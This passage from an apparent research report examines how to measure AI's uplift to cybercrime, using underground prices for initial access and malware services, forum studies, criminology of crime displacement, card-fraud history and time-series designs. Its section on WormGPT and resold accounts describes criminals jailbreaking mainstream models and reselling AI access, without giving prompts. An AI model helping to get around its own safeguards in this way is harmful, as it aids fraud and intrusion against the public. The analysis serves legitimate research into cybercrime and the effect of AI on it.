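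Other sellers rent out phishing kits, such as Tycoon2FA, or "crypters", which disguise malware so antivirus software misses it. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of the Russian-language forum Exploit, found prices from a few dollars for disguising one file by hand to $8,000–12,000 a month for an exclusive service. Zero-day exploits can cost far more. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) gives listed prices from 2012 of $5,000–30,000 for Adobe Reader and $100,000–250,000 for Apple's iOS.

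The newest goods are AI products: chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, accounts on ordinary AI services, and API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the account holder's expense.

### How prices could reveal uplift

Suppose sellers of some criminal service complete 100 jobs a month at $1,000 each, and that for every $100 the price rises, buyers want 10 fewer jobs and sellers are willing to do 10 more. AI could change this market in several ways.

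| What AI does | Price | Jobs a month | Sellers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Cuts the seller's cost by $400 a job | $800 | 120 | $96,000 |
| Makes the service more useful, so buyers want 40 more jobs at any price | $1,200 | 120 | $144,000 |
| Lets buyers do some of the work themselves, so they want 40 fewer jobs at any price | $800 | 80 | $64,000 |
| Cuts the cost and makes the service more useful | $1,000 | 140 | $140,000 |

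The price alone doesn't distinguish these cases. It falls to $800 both when the trade is growing and when it is shrinking, and it stays the same when sales grow by 40 percent. The case in which buyers do the work themselves is the easiest to misread, because attackers gain from AI even though prices and sales both fall.

Knowing the number of sales as well as the price separates these cases from each other, but not from causes unrelated to AI. A sudden increase in the supply of stolen passwords would cut an access broker's costs, just as AI might. If the police shut down a money-laundering service, some buyers would leave the market, which would look as if they had started doing the work themselves.

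### The price of a way into a company

The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported the 69 percent fall using data from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm. Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026) gives the average price as $1,427 at the start of 2023 and $439 at the start of 2026. The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* from the security company Flashpoint attributes the entire fall to an oversupply of automated tooling. Chainalysis is more cautious and names AI together with "infostealer" logs, the collections of passwords that malware copies from infected computers, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

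Chainalysis also traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025, roughly the same as in previous years. This is the only figure here that measures actual payments. Chapman (2026) reports in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* that the average offer in 2025 was about $671. If real prices fell as far as advertised ones, from $1,427 to $671, brokers must have more than doubled their number of sales to take in the same $14 million. Lower prices and more sales suggest that access became cheaper to supply. Consistent with this, the share of Mandiant's ransomware investigations that began with an earlier break-in by someone else doubled to 30 percent in 2025.

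That calculation depends heavily on the advertised prices being real. At $671 each, $14 million would pay for about 21,000 sales a year, but Rapid7 found only 530 sale threads on five forums in the second half of 2025. Even though one thread can offer several networks, either most sales happen elsewhere or the true average price is much higher.

Several things other than AI could have made access cheaper:

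- Brokers may be selling smaller victims. Cyberint found that 60.5 percent of listings in 2024 were for organizations with revenue between $5 million and $50 million.
- Ransomware gangs may expect to earn less from each victim. Only 28 percent of victims paid in 2025, a record low.
- Infostealer logs could have produced the glut of access without any help from AI.

Demand for access doesn't seem to have collapsed, though, because the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50 percent. Early counts of ransomware income barely changed, from $813 million for 2024 (Chainalysis) to $820 million for 2025 (Flashpoint). Flashpoint reports a fall of about 8 percent, but it compares the early count for 2025 with a more complete one for 2024.

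In Rapid7's series, by contrast, the average opening price that brokers asked rose from $2,726 in the second half of 2024 to $113,275 a year later. Rapid7 concludes that brokers have become greedier and more resourceful, but it also added two forums to its sample, and one of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest prices. If every thread had one price, the DarkForums average would have been about $260,000, about 40 times the $6,400 average on RAMP, the other new forum. RAMP's average isn't very informative either, because two users posted 78.8 percent of its threads.

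| Source | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkweb IQ, in Invezz | Start of 2023 to start of 2026 | Average price, apparently of offers | $1,427 → $439 |
| Rapid7, all forums | Second half of 2024 to second half of 2025 | Average opening price, on three forums and then five | $2,726 → $113,275 |
| Rapid7, Exploit only | Same | Average opening price | Six times as high |
| Rapid7, BreachForums only | Same | Average opening price | Halved |
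| Cyberint | 2024 | Most listings | $500–3,000 |
| Chainalysis, in The Record | 2025 | Payments to brokers | About $14 million in total |

Prices moved in opposite directions even on forums that stayed in Rapid7's sample. On Exploit, they rose sixfold while victims' average revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million, so bigger victims can't explain the rise.

Reports also don't always distinguish asking prices from sale prices. Rapid7's press release calls its 2024 figure an "average sale price", while the later analysis calls it the base price of offerings. Flashpoint describes Darkweb IQ's figure as the cost of access "sold", and Chapman describes the 2025 average as an asking price.

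### Why underground prices mislead

A few expensive listings also raise the average price. Dark Reading's *Average Cost to Buy Access to a Compromised Company* reports that the typical price of access was $1,000 but the mean was $5,400 in a year-long survey by the intelligence firm KELA.

The contents of a listing matter as well. On Genesis Market, *Malware Finances and Operations* estimated the price of an infected device as

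*price = $0.05 × number of accounts + $6.26*

If the typical device on sale had logins for 20 accounts instead of 100, the predicted price would fall from $11.26 to $7.26, even though an identical device would cost the same as before. A price index would have to compare similar goods, which most published averages don't do.

Fraud among sellers is a deeper problem. Suppose a working login to a company is worth $1,000 to a gang, but half of the logins on offer are fake and buyers can't check before paying. A login is then worth $500 on average. Sellers who have real access and won't take less than $600 leave the market, which raises the share of fakes and lowers the price again. If a forum then cracks down on fraud and the share of fakes falls to 20 percent, buyers will pay up to $800. That is 60 percent more than the earlier $500, even though what attackers can do hasn't changed.

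Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio applied this reasoning to open criminal markets in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). Somebody who could easily turn a stolen account into $1,000 would not sell it for $5, so a very low price suggests that the goods are fake or that getting the money out is the hard part. They argue that organized groups that deal with trusted partners make the real profits, and that open markets are left with beginners and the people who cheat them.

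Forums try to limit fraud. On Exploit, moderators encourage and sometimes require buyers to pay through an escrow service, and demand deposits of $1,000 to $1,800 from some sellers. Sophos' *Laughter in the dark* nevertheless describes scammers who defraud other scammers, and victims who try to get even.

Many deals also have no listed price. Brokers on RAMP, for example, often seek a share of the eventual ransom instead of a fixed fee. Police action moves sellers from one forum to another, which changes the sample. On BreachForums, the number of access threads fell by about half after the arrest of a leading seller known as IntelBroker. Pricing in bitcoin adds another distortion, because a listing at 0.01 bitcoin costs 50 percent more in dollars when bitcoin rises by 50 percent.

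### From WormGPT to resold accounts

WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was the best known of the chatbots that sellers marketed to criminals. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, found mentions of 27 such products in forum threads from the first seven months of 2025, but only six came up more than twice. One forum user dismissed WormGPT as a middleman that passed requests to ChatGPT with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. The apparent developers of another much-publicized product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", according to Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*

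Interest in these products has declined since early 2024, but many criminals turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead. After late 2024, they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

Others buy access to mainstream models at a discount. In June 2025, a seller on Exploit advertised Google accounts for $80 each, with a subscription that normally costs $250 a month. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers of API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It also describes a tool called Apex AI, which was advertised in April 2026 for card fraud and malware. Sophos did not verify that the tools worked. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in scams in 2026, mostly by people pretending to resell access to Claude.

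Hughes and colleagues suggest using prices to measure how well safeguards work. They noticed forum users in 2023 charging $1 per fake nude image, which suggests ordinary users couldn't easily make such images themselves. If a jailbroken service costs $200 a month and a similar ordinary one costs $20, the extra $180 is a rough measure of the obstacle safeguards create. The gap would shrink if safeguards got weaker, but also if free open models became good enough that nobody needed a jailbreak.

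Resold access seems to matter more now than it did in 2025. The NCSC's November statement, which Martin reports, links "illegal API resellers" to real intrusions, though it gives no prices or volumes. Forum advertisements show only that someone is trying to sell access.

Chainalysis found that scam operations whose payment records linked them to AI providers took in $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams, according to Crypto Valley Journal. The difference doesn't measure AI uplift, because large operations can afford more tools of every kind.

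### What forum users say about AI

Dupont and colleagues used an AI search tool from Flare Systems, a threat intelligence company, to find discussions of malicious AI use between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads. After reviewing summaries, they kept 163 threads, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They sorted the content into themes by hand and concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity".

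Many posters complained that AI wrote buggy code and couldn't handle complex tasks. Some warned that OpenAI and Anthropic watch their users and cooperate with the police, or that a criminal AI service might secretly copy whatever its customers stole. Doubts about AI's value made up only 8.8 percent of the material coded in the study, compared with 24.4 percent for ways to misuse mainstream AI products, though commentators often summarize the study as a finding of general skepticism.

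Hughes and colleagues searched a much larger collection, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's CrimeBB database, which holds more than 100 million posts. Using terms such as "GPT" and "Claude", they found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 10, 2025. Software grouped the threads by topic, and the researchers analyzed about 3,200 of them closely.

The researchers found AI mostly in spam websites, social media bots, romance scams and other schemes that earn little per victim. Coding assistants saved time for people who could already program but did little for beginners, who could get ready-made scripts anyway. They saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability.

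They used a language model to pick out relevant threads for one of their samples. That sample overrepresented long discussions of AI-assisted coding and would have given a "wholly misleading" picture by itself, because the more common uses of AI turned up only in the other samples. Dupont and colleagues also started from an AI search, so their threads may overrepresent people who like to talk about AI.

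The mood on the forums changed in 2026. Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 10 and found forum users adopting Claude on a large scale from January onward, mainly for ordinary programming. The number of AI-related threads grew to 175,290. If both samples were drawn in the same way, that is about 11,000 new threads a month, compared with about 2,600 before. Some of the increase may come from forums or older threads added to the database later.

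Other evidence is consistent with this. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet* had counted fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year on one prominent Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. In 2026, Sophos saw more recruiters advertising for AI specialists and saw malware writers worrying that AI would take their work.

Many forum users said that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. These worries may be the closest thing in the forum data to a sign of uplift, since we would expect them if buyers had begun to do the work themselves with AI. But each programmer could also have less work because many more people were offering to program, even if the total amount of paid work grew. Some of the newcomers may be developers who had lost legitimate work. Users also repeatedly announced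 finished AI-assisted projects and then complained that they couldn't make money from them.

### Do skilled attackers discuss their tools?

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, the forums would show it. Useful methods normally lead to guides, paid services and customer support, and anyone who could demonstrate a real gain would win status and customers. They found almost none of this for AI-run hacking.

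The opposing view is that the best attackers keep quiet. Dupont and colleagues note that valuable knowledge loses its value when others share it, and that some posters are undercover security analysts trying to fit in. Their sample included elite forums, and they rated 31.9 percent of threads as technically advanced, so it wasn't made up only of beginners. But experts can have advanced discussions without revealing their best methods.

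Silence on the forums is also weak evidence because people may have little to discuss when a method already works or a legal product meets their needs. In Hughes and colleagues' own data, discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined. They think it declined because the method worked and people no longer needed advice. When users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents. No underground market formed because the legal product was good enough. The same could be true of hacking frameworks that anyone can download for free. Sophos found a forum user recommending one of these, an AI assistant for security testing called Metatron, in April 2026.

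Forum discussions also seem to understate AI use compared with provider logs. Most of the accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude to develop malware while forum users were still debating whether AI could write it.

Forum discussions also gave little warning of the increase in attacks that autumn. As late as July 2026, Hughes and colleagues found that forum users mainly discussed using AI agents for dull administrative work and running bots. Two months later, the NCSC began to see more intrusions carried out by AI agents. Forum users may have adopted the new frameworks in those two months, or the attackers who used them first may never have discussed them in public.

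## What does criminology know about crimes that shift and criminals who innovate?

Criminals changed their methods long before AI, and criminologists have studied how. Crime often moves from one method or victim to another, so a single indicator can rise or fall much more than crime as a whole. New criminal methods also tend to spread slowly at first and then quickly, so a tool's effects may appear long after its release. Most of this research concerns burglary, robbery and other crimes in physical places, and some of it applies poorly to online crime.

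### Displacement and its opposite

Displacement is the movement of crime to another place, time, target, method or type of offense when circumstances change. In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, Guerette (2009) applies the word only to changes offenders make in response to crime prevention. Some criminologists add a sixth form, in which new offenders take over from those who have quit or gone to prison. Guerette prefers to call this replacement, because no offender has changed their behavior.

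Prevention can also reduce crime that it doesn't target. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994) calls this diffusion of benefits and describes two ways it can happen. One is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate the risk of getting caught. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The other is discouragement, in which offenders decide that a crime is no longer worth the effort. Online, an intruder who knows that some exposed servers are decoys may also avoid real ones.

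Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. The evaluations contained 572 checks for displacement or diffusion. The examples in this table are hypothetical, but the percentages come from Guerette's guide.

| What changes | Online example | Share of checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Fraudsters leave British bank customers for Australian ones | 47% | 23% | 37% |
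| Offense | A card thief takes up investment scams | 24% | 26% | 16% |
| Target | A ransomware gang moves from hospitals to small clinics | 14% | 33% | 24% |
| Method | Phishers switch from email to the telephone | 9% | 22% | 12% |
| Time | Intruders wait for the weekend, when fewer defenders are at work | 5% | 36% | 16% |
| Offender | A new broker takes over an arrested rival's customers | Not counted | – | – |
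| All checks | | 100% | 26% | 27% |

The 26 percent is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. The evidence is fairly loose because, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, the reviewers recorded anything "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer.

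The review gives good reason not to assume that every fall in one kind of online attack causes an equal rise in another, but it doesn't provide a displacement rate for hackers. Nearly half of the checks looked for crime moving to another place, and only 49 looked for a change of method, the form that matters most here. Guerette also warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. The evaluations would probably have missed a burglar's switch to online fraud and counted it as a success.

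AI may also weaken one of the reasons displacement is limited. Guerette writes that offenders tend to stick to familiar methods and targets, and that usually only highly motivated ones will bother to learn new skills. A chatbot that explains an unfamiliar method makes learning easier. If this weakens the limit on displacement, criminals will switch methods more readily as AI improves, and indicators that track only one method will become less reliable.

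### Measuring how much crime moved

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a simple measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ):

*WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)*

*A* is the number of targeted crimes, *B* is the number of crimes in the place or category they may move to, and *C* is a control that the prevention measure shouldn't affect. The 0 and 1 stand for before and after the measure.

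Suppose banks introduce a security check against one type of fraud. Cases of that type fall from 200 to 120 a month, cases of a similar type rise from 100 to 130, and the control stays at 1,000. The quotient is

*(0.13 − 0.10) ÷ (0.12 − 0.20) = 0.03 ÷ −0.08 = −0.375*

The check prevented 80 cases of the targeted fraud, but 30 more cases of the similar type occurred, so over a third of the prevented fraud shifted to the similar type. Cahill (2011) explains in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* that a quotient between 0 and −1 means partial displacement, one below −1 means the harm elsewhere outweighed the gain, and a positive one means diffusion of benefits. These interpretations apply only if the targeted crime fell relative to the control.

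The answer depends heavily on the control. If the control had risen from 1,000 to 1,300 because online crime was growing everywhere, the similar fraud would have merely matched that growth, so the quotient would be zero. If the control had fallen to 900 because the new check scared off other fraudsters too, the quotient would be −0.67, which greatly overstates the displacement. Clarke and Weisburd point out that past evaluations may have made this kind of mistake by using controls that also benefited from the intervention.

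The quotient also has no workable margin of error and becomes unstable when the counts are small. Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, therefore add up the changes instead of dividing them, and give *A* and *B* a control each:

*net change = change in A − change in A's control + change in B − change in B's control*

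If the eight counts behind this sum vary independently and at random, its standard error is the square root of their total. In the bank example, with controls that stay at 200 and 100, the net change is −50 and the standard error is √1,150, or about 34. A fall of 50 is about 1.5 standard errors, too small to rule out chance at the usual 5 percent significance level. Cyber incidents are even harder to judge because they come in clusters. When a break-in at one Japanese contractor produces dozens of reports, the counts vary far more than this formula assumes.

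### When AI draws criminals to a method

Studies of displacement mostly examine what happens when criminals lose an opportunity, but AI creates new ones, and criminals may give up other crimes to pursue them. Suppose fraudsters commit 1,000 frauds a month by email and 100 by telephone. AI then makes telephone fraud easier, and they move 400 of the email frauds to the telephone. Telephone fraud rises fivefold and email fraud falls by 40 percent, but the total stays at 1,100 a month.

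Analysts would report a sharp rise in AI-driven crime if they had only the telephone figures, and a decline if they had only the email figures. AI may still have given the fraudsters some uplift, since they presumably switched to the telephone because it earned them more or took less work, but a count of frauds can't measure that gain. The fall in email phishing as a way into companies may partly reflect a similar shift.

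### How chip cards moved fraud

The best-documented shift of this kind is in payment card fraud. Criminals can easily copy a card's magnetic stripe but not its chip. The chip offers no protection, however, when someone types a stolen card number into a website.

Britain had largely switched to chip and PIN cards by 2005. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports payments association figures showing that fraud by internet, phone and mail order rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, while all card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. Other card fraud therefore fell by £53.6 million, and the increase in remote fraud offset 38 percent of that. Chip and PIN probably didn't cause the whole increase. Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK* reports that online card payments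 had grown fivefold since 1999, which would have brought more remote fraud anyway.

Later figures come from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* and from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which covers the British banking industry.

| UK losses | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | £98.6m | £212.7m |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m |
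| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m |

Counterfeit losses had fallen by 2006 from £129.7 million in 2004, so chip and PIN seemed to be working. Over the next two years they rose by 72 percent as criminals adapted, which an evaluation ending in 2006 would have missed. Chip cards still had a magnetic stripe, and criminals used British card details in countries that had not yet adopted chips. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports that fraud abroad nearly doubled in two years. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a blog post by Cambridge security researchers, describes the dip in 2005 and 2006 as the time when criminals were changing tactics.

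Counterfeit losses have fallen by 97 percent since 2008, but criminals still commit other kinds of card fraud. Remote purchase fraud more than doubled, from 1.4 million cases in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, while the money lost to it barely changed because the average loss per case fell. UK Finance attributes the smaller average loss to extra security checks such as one-time passcodes, which criminals get around by tricking cardholders into revealing them. Total card fraud fell by about a third as a share of card spending.

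The US adopted chip cards later. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), a Federal Reserve report, covers the fastest part of the change. Between 2015 and 2016, the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2 to 26.4 percent. In-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The overall fraud rate fell only slightly, from 13.55 to 13.46 cents per $100 spent.

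Remote fraud grew one and a half times as much as in-person fraud fell, but spending also grew. The report's fraud rates imply that if only spending had changed, 2016 would have seen about $3.79 billion of in-person fraud and $3.77 billion of remote fraud. Actual in-person fraud was $0.88 billion lower and remote fraud was $0.80 billion higher, so about nine-tenths of the avoided in-person fraud may have moved to remote fraud. The true share is probably lower, because card fraud rates had already been rising between 2012 and 2015.

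British fraud now seems to be shifting again. In 2025, losses from payments that customers did not authorize fell by £41 million. Scams that divert a payment to an impostor, for example with a fake invoice, cost victims about £21 million less than the year before. Investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams cost them about £113 million more. Even if both declines came entirely from fraud shifting to these growing scams, the shift would explain only £62 million of the increase.

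AI may account for some of the remaining £51 million, since it can help a fraudster keep up a long romance or investment conversation. Another partial explanation, from UK Finance, is that victims of these scams can take years to realize what has happened, so many of the cases recorded in 2025 began earlier.

### How criminals take up new tools

Displacement is usually a response to a particular obstacle. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing distinguishes it from adaptation, a slower process in which offenders as a group discover new weaknesses. The criminologist Paul Ekblom wrote about adaptive criminals in *Gearing Up Against Crime* (1997). His *Future Imperfect* (winter 2001/02) describes a "never-ending arms race" between offenders and the people who try to stop them, in which knowledge of what works against crime steadily loses its value. The Police Foundation's *Crime prevention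 must become a central, systematised feature of public policy* (2026) argues that new technology is speeding up this race and that the police are falling further behind.

One of Ekblom's examples is a universal socket spanner sold in mail-order catalogues. Unusually shaped bolts had protected fittings in public buildings because ordinary spanners couldn't grip them. The new tool gripped them all, which made the strategy useless. AI could do the same to defenses that depend on attackers lacking time or specialized knowledge. A company may be safe today because its software is so obscure that no criminal has bothered to study it, but an AI agent could study it with little effort.

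Ekblom also uses Ken Pease's term "crime harvest" for the wave of crime that follows the release of a product designed without security in mind, such as early mobile phones. Manufacturers add protection afterward. The Police Foundation's *Crime and the pros and cons of the internet of things* (2018) applies the idea to connected household devices. It cites the Mirai attack of October 2016, in which hacked devices temporarily took Twitter, PayPal and Netflix offline.

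AI products may be producing their own crime harvest, since many of the ransomware victims in Semperis' survey reported attacks on their AI systems. This harvest should shrink once makers secure their products, but AI uplift need not, because attackers who have learned to use AI can turn it on other targets.

Routine activity theory explains why better tools do not necessarily lead to more crime. According to the theory, a crime requires a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a guardian able to protect it. Clarke and Weisburd note that the amount of crime therefore depends on targets and guardians as much as on offenders. Ekblom's version adds the offender's resources, including software, knowledge and skills. AI gives attackers skills, helps defenders find flaws, and adds targets when companies install AI systems that attackers can manipulate, so on balance it could increase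 or reduce the number of attacks.

### Slow starts and sudden growth

Innovations often spread along an S-shaped curve. A few early adopters try something new, imitators follow in growing numbers, and growth slows when most of the people who could use it already do. Clarke and Weisburd quote an explanation of this kind for a wave of bus and subway robberies in New York in the 1970s. The explanation was that once a few robbers had shown the crime was fairly safe and profitable, others tried it and robberies shot up.

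A simple model shows how this could look for an AI tool. Suppose 1,000 attackers could use the tool and 10 do so at first. Each month, every user inspires one more attacker to try it, except that some of those they inspire are using it already:

*new users = current users × (1 − current users ÷ 1,000)*

The tool has 77 users after three months, 474 after six and 994 after nine. Growth is fastest in the seventh month, when about 250 attackers start using it, even though it hasn't improved since its release. An analyst who looked for an effect in the first three months would find almost nothing.

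Packaging can start a second period of rapid growth by letting less skilled people use the tool. In an example from Ekblom, a mathematics student cracked a satellite television company's security code and spread the procedure on the internet, so customers could watch for free without knowing any mathematics. If a packaged version of the AI tool raised the number of potential users from 1,000 to 5,000 after six months, there would be about 2,750 users after nine months instead of 994.

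The events of 2026 are consistent with this. Models able to solve RAND's hacking exercises were public by April, but the NCSC dates its "marked rise" from September and links it to ready-made frameworks. However, an S-curve can fit almost any delay if the growth rate is chosen afterward. The theory is properly tested only if someone predicts the delay in advance or counts the users separately from the attacks.

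It also matters who is behind the additional attacks. Suppose 100 attackers carry out 10 attacks each, and the total then doubles to 2,000. The increase could come from 100 newcomers or from the original 100 each attacking twice as often. Guerette's account of motivation suggests that career criminals will adopt a difficult tool first and that opportunists will wait until it is easy to use. Consistent with this, Hughes and colleagues found that coding assistants mostly helped forum users who could already program.

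An influx of newcomers should produce more unfamiliar malware and servers, more beginners' mistakes and a higher share of failed attacks. If the same groups had instead become more productive, investigators would see familiar tools and servers used against more victims. These signs are imperfect, because a veteran can change names and servers, and AI may help a beginner avoid obvious mistakes. New names also appear when newcomers replace criminals who have gone to prison, so a count of new names has to allow for those who left.

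### Where the older research fits badly

Distance is the most obvious difference between street crime and online crime. Criminologists expect displaced crime to stay close to its original location, because offenders know the area and travel takes effort. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), a review of 43 studies, found that displacement was uncommon even across larger areas. But an online attacker can switch from a company in Leeds to one in Osaka without travelling. The surge in fraud abroad with British card details shows how easily criminals can cross borders when they only need to send data.

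Familiarity probably still limits online criminals, though in a different way. A phisher needs to know the victim's language and have a way to collect the money, and a ransomware gang may know only certain kinds of networks. AI translates well but doesn't supply a trusted money launderer, so it would probably remove only some of these limits. Police operations against attack-for-hire services provide more direct evidence of how online offenders respond to a lost opportunity.

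Crime categories are also too coarse to show many important shifts. The Federal Reserve's definition of payments fraud excludes payments that victims make themselves, so a thief who switched from copying cards to running investment scams would drop out of the count. Clarke and Weisburd quote Pease's argument that even total displacement would be undetectable if offenders scattered into many different crimes. Suppose offenders replace 80 prevented crimes with 80 others, spread evenly across 16 categories that each had 100 crimes. Each category rises by 5, but chance alone changes a count of 100 by 10 or more about a third of the time.

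Finer categories would help only up to a point. Dividing fraud by method, target and country makes it easier to see where criminals went, but leaves fewer cases in each category and so more random variation. Labels also change as a method becomes better known. Investigators may start to record "AI voice fraud" separately from telephone fraud, and the new category will then grow from zero even if callers behave as before.

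Finally, much crime that looks new is old crime committed with new tools. Phishing is a form of confidence trick, and the NCSC says the frameworks it saw in 2026 exploit familiar weaknesses. When choosing indicators, researchers should therefore look for more of the same crimes rather than new kinds. But the familiarity of the crimes does not show that uplift is small. The thieves with the universal spanner were still stealing fittings from public buildings, and the new tool let them take ones that had been safe for years.

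## Which study designs could separate AI from other causes?

If AI mostly helps criminals commit familiar crimes, researchers have to find its effect in crime figures that were already rising and falling for other reasons. The most promising designs compare attacks that AI should help with attacks that it shouldn't. A before-and-after comparison alone can't separate AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Researchers have used both approaches to measure how police action affects cybercrime, but AI's effect is harder to measure because attackers adopt it gradually.

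### Seven rival causes

| Cause | What it can raise | What it can lower |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | Attacks on the countries involved | Attacks elsewhere, if attackers switch targets |
| Police action | Reprisals, and business for surviving criminal services | Attacks over the following weeks |
| Higher ransomware profits | The number of attackers and the price of access to companies | Other crimes that those attackers give up |
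| Stronger defenses | Recorded incidents, if monitoring improves | Successful attacks and losses |
| More exposed software | Attacks, disclosed vulnerabilities and exploited vulnerabilities | The average loss, if the newly exposed firms are small |
| Defenders' own use of AI | Disclosed vulnerabilities and detected attacks | Successful attacks, once organizations install the fixes |
| Security firms' commercial interest in alarming figures | The published share of attacks that involve AI | Nothing obvious |

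These causes can hide uplift as well as imitate it. Defenders' use of AI is especially difficult to separate because it is also an effect of AI. Suppose AI makes attackers 50 percent more successful against unchanged defenses, and defenders use AI to stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Breaches then fall by 25 percent. A study of total breaches would correctly find that AI had reduced them, but it would miss the 50 percent uplift to attackers.

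### Looking for a break in the trend

An interrupted time series tests whether a trend changed level or slope at a known date:

*Y = b0 + b1 t + b2 D + b3 (t − T) D + error*

*Y* is the number of attacks in week *t*, and *T* is the week of the event. *D* is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The coefficient *b0* is the level at the start, *b1* is the weekly growth before the event, *b2* is the jump at the event, and *b3* is the change in weekly growth afterward.

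Suppose there are 100 attacks a week at the start and the number grows by 2 a week. In week 50 a new tool comes out, attacks jump by 20, and growth rises to 3 a week. Without the tool, week 60 would have had 100 + 2 × 60 = 220 attacks. With it, the jump adds 20 and ten weeks of faster growth add 10, which makes 250, so the estimated effect in that week is 30 attacks.

This estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, that nothing else changed in week 50, and that the same share of attacks was recorded throughout. Busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, so 100 weeks of data contain less information than 100 unrelated observations, and an analyst who ignores this will be too confident in the estimate.

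### What police, a pandemic and a war did to cybercrime

The best precedents are studies of "booters", websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy machines to count these attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019. Its model accounted for steady growth and seasonal changes, including Easter, because attacks rise during school holidays. The study found five significant drops in attacks.

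| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attacks, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

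Collier and colleagues first looked for unusual drops and then matched them to events. The period contained about a dozen police actions and court cases, so a drop could easily fall near one by chance, and the usual significance tests overstate the certainty.

Differences between countries make the causal explanation more convincing. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in most of the countries studied but rose by 146 percent in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. A general decline in demand for booters would not explain the Dutch increase, which Collier and colleagues interpret as revenge.

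Police tried again on a larger scale on December 14, 2022, seizing 49 domains belonging to the biggest booters. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent. A second round of seizures in May 2023 made little difference, and the overall effect lasted six weeks at most.

Outside shocks can also be short. *Turning Up the Dial* (Vu, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) analyzed nearly 190,000 contracts between HackForums users from June 2018 to June 2020. New contracts rose from about 8,000 a month before the pandemic to more than 13,000 in April 2020, then dropped. Every category of trade grew, so the paper describes the pandemic as stimulating the market rather than transforming it.

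In March 2019 the forum made contracts compulsory for all deals. The number of contracts created rose by 172 percent in a month, while the number completed rose by only 73 percent. Much of the increase in new contracts was a change in record keeping, but an analyst who didn't know about the rule would have read it as a very large and highly significant jump in trade.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many commentators expected volunteer hackers to play a large part in the war. In *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) collected data from the first half of that year, covering 1.7 million denial-of-service attacks and about 358,000 reports of website defacements, in which intruders replace a site's content with their own message. Russia's share of the world's defacements rose from 0.6 percent on the day before the invasion to 14.5 percent on the day of the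 invasion, and the rise lasted about two weeks. Denial-of-service attacks on the two countries rose about a week later and stayed high for about a month. Over the six months, Russia and Ukraine accounted for only 2.15 percent of verified defacements.

Such a spike can be the work of very few people. One person carried out 178 of the 209 defacements of Russian sites on the day of the invasion. Researchers looking for AI uplift should therefore count attackers as well as attacks, where they can tell attackers apart.

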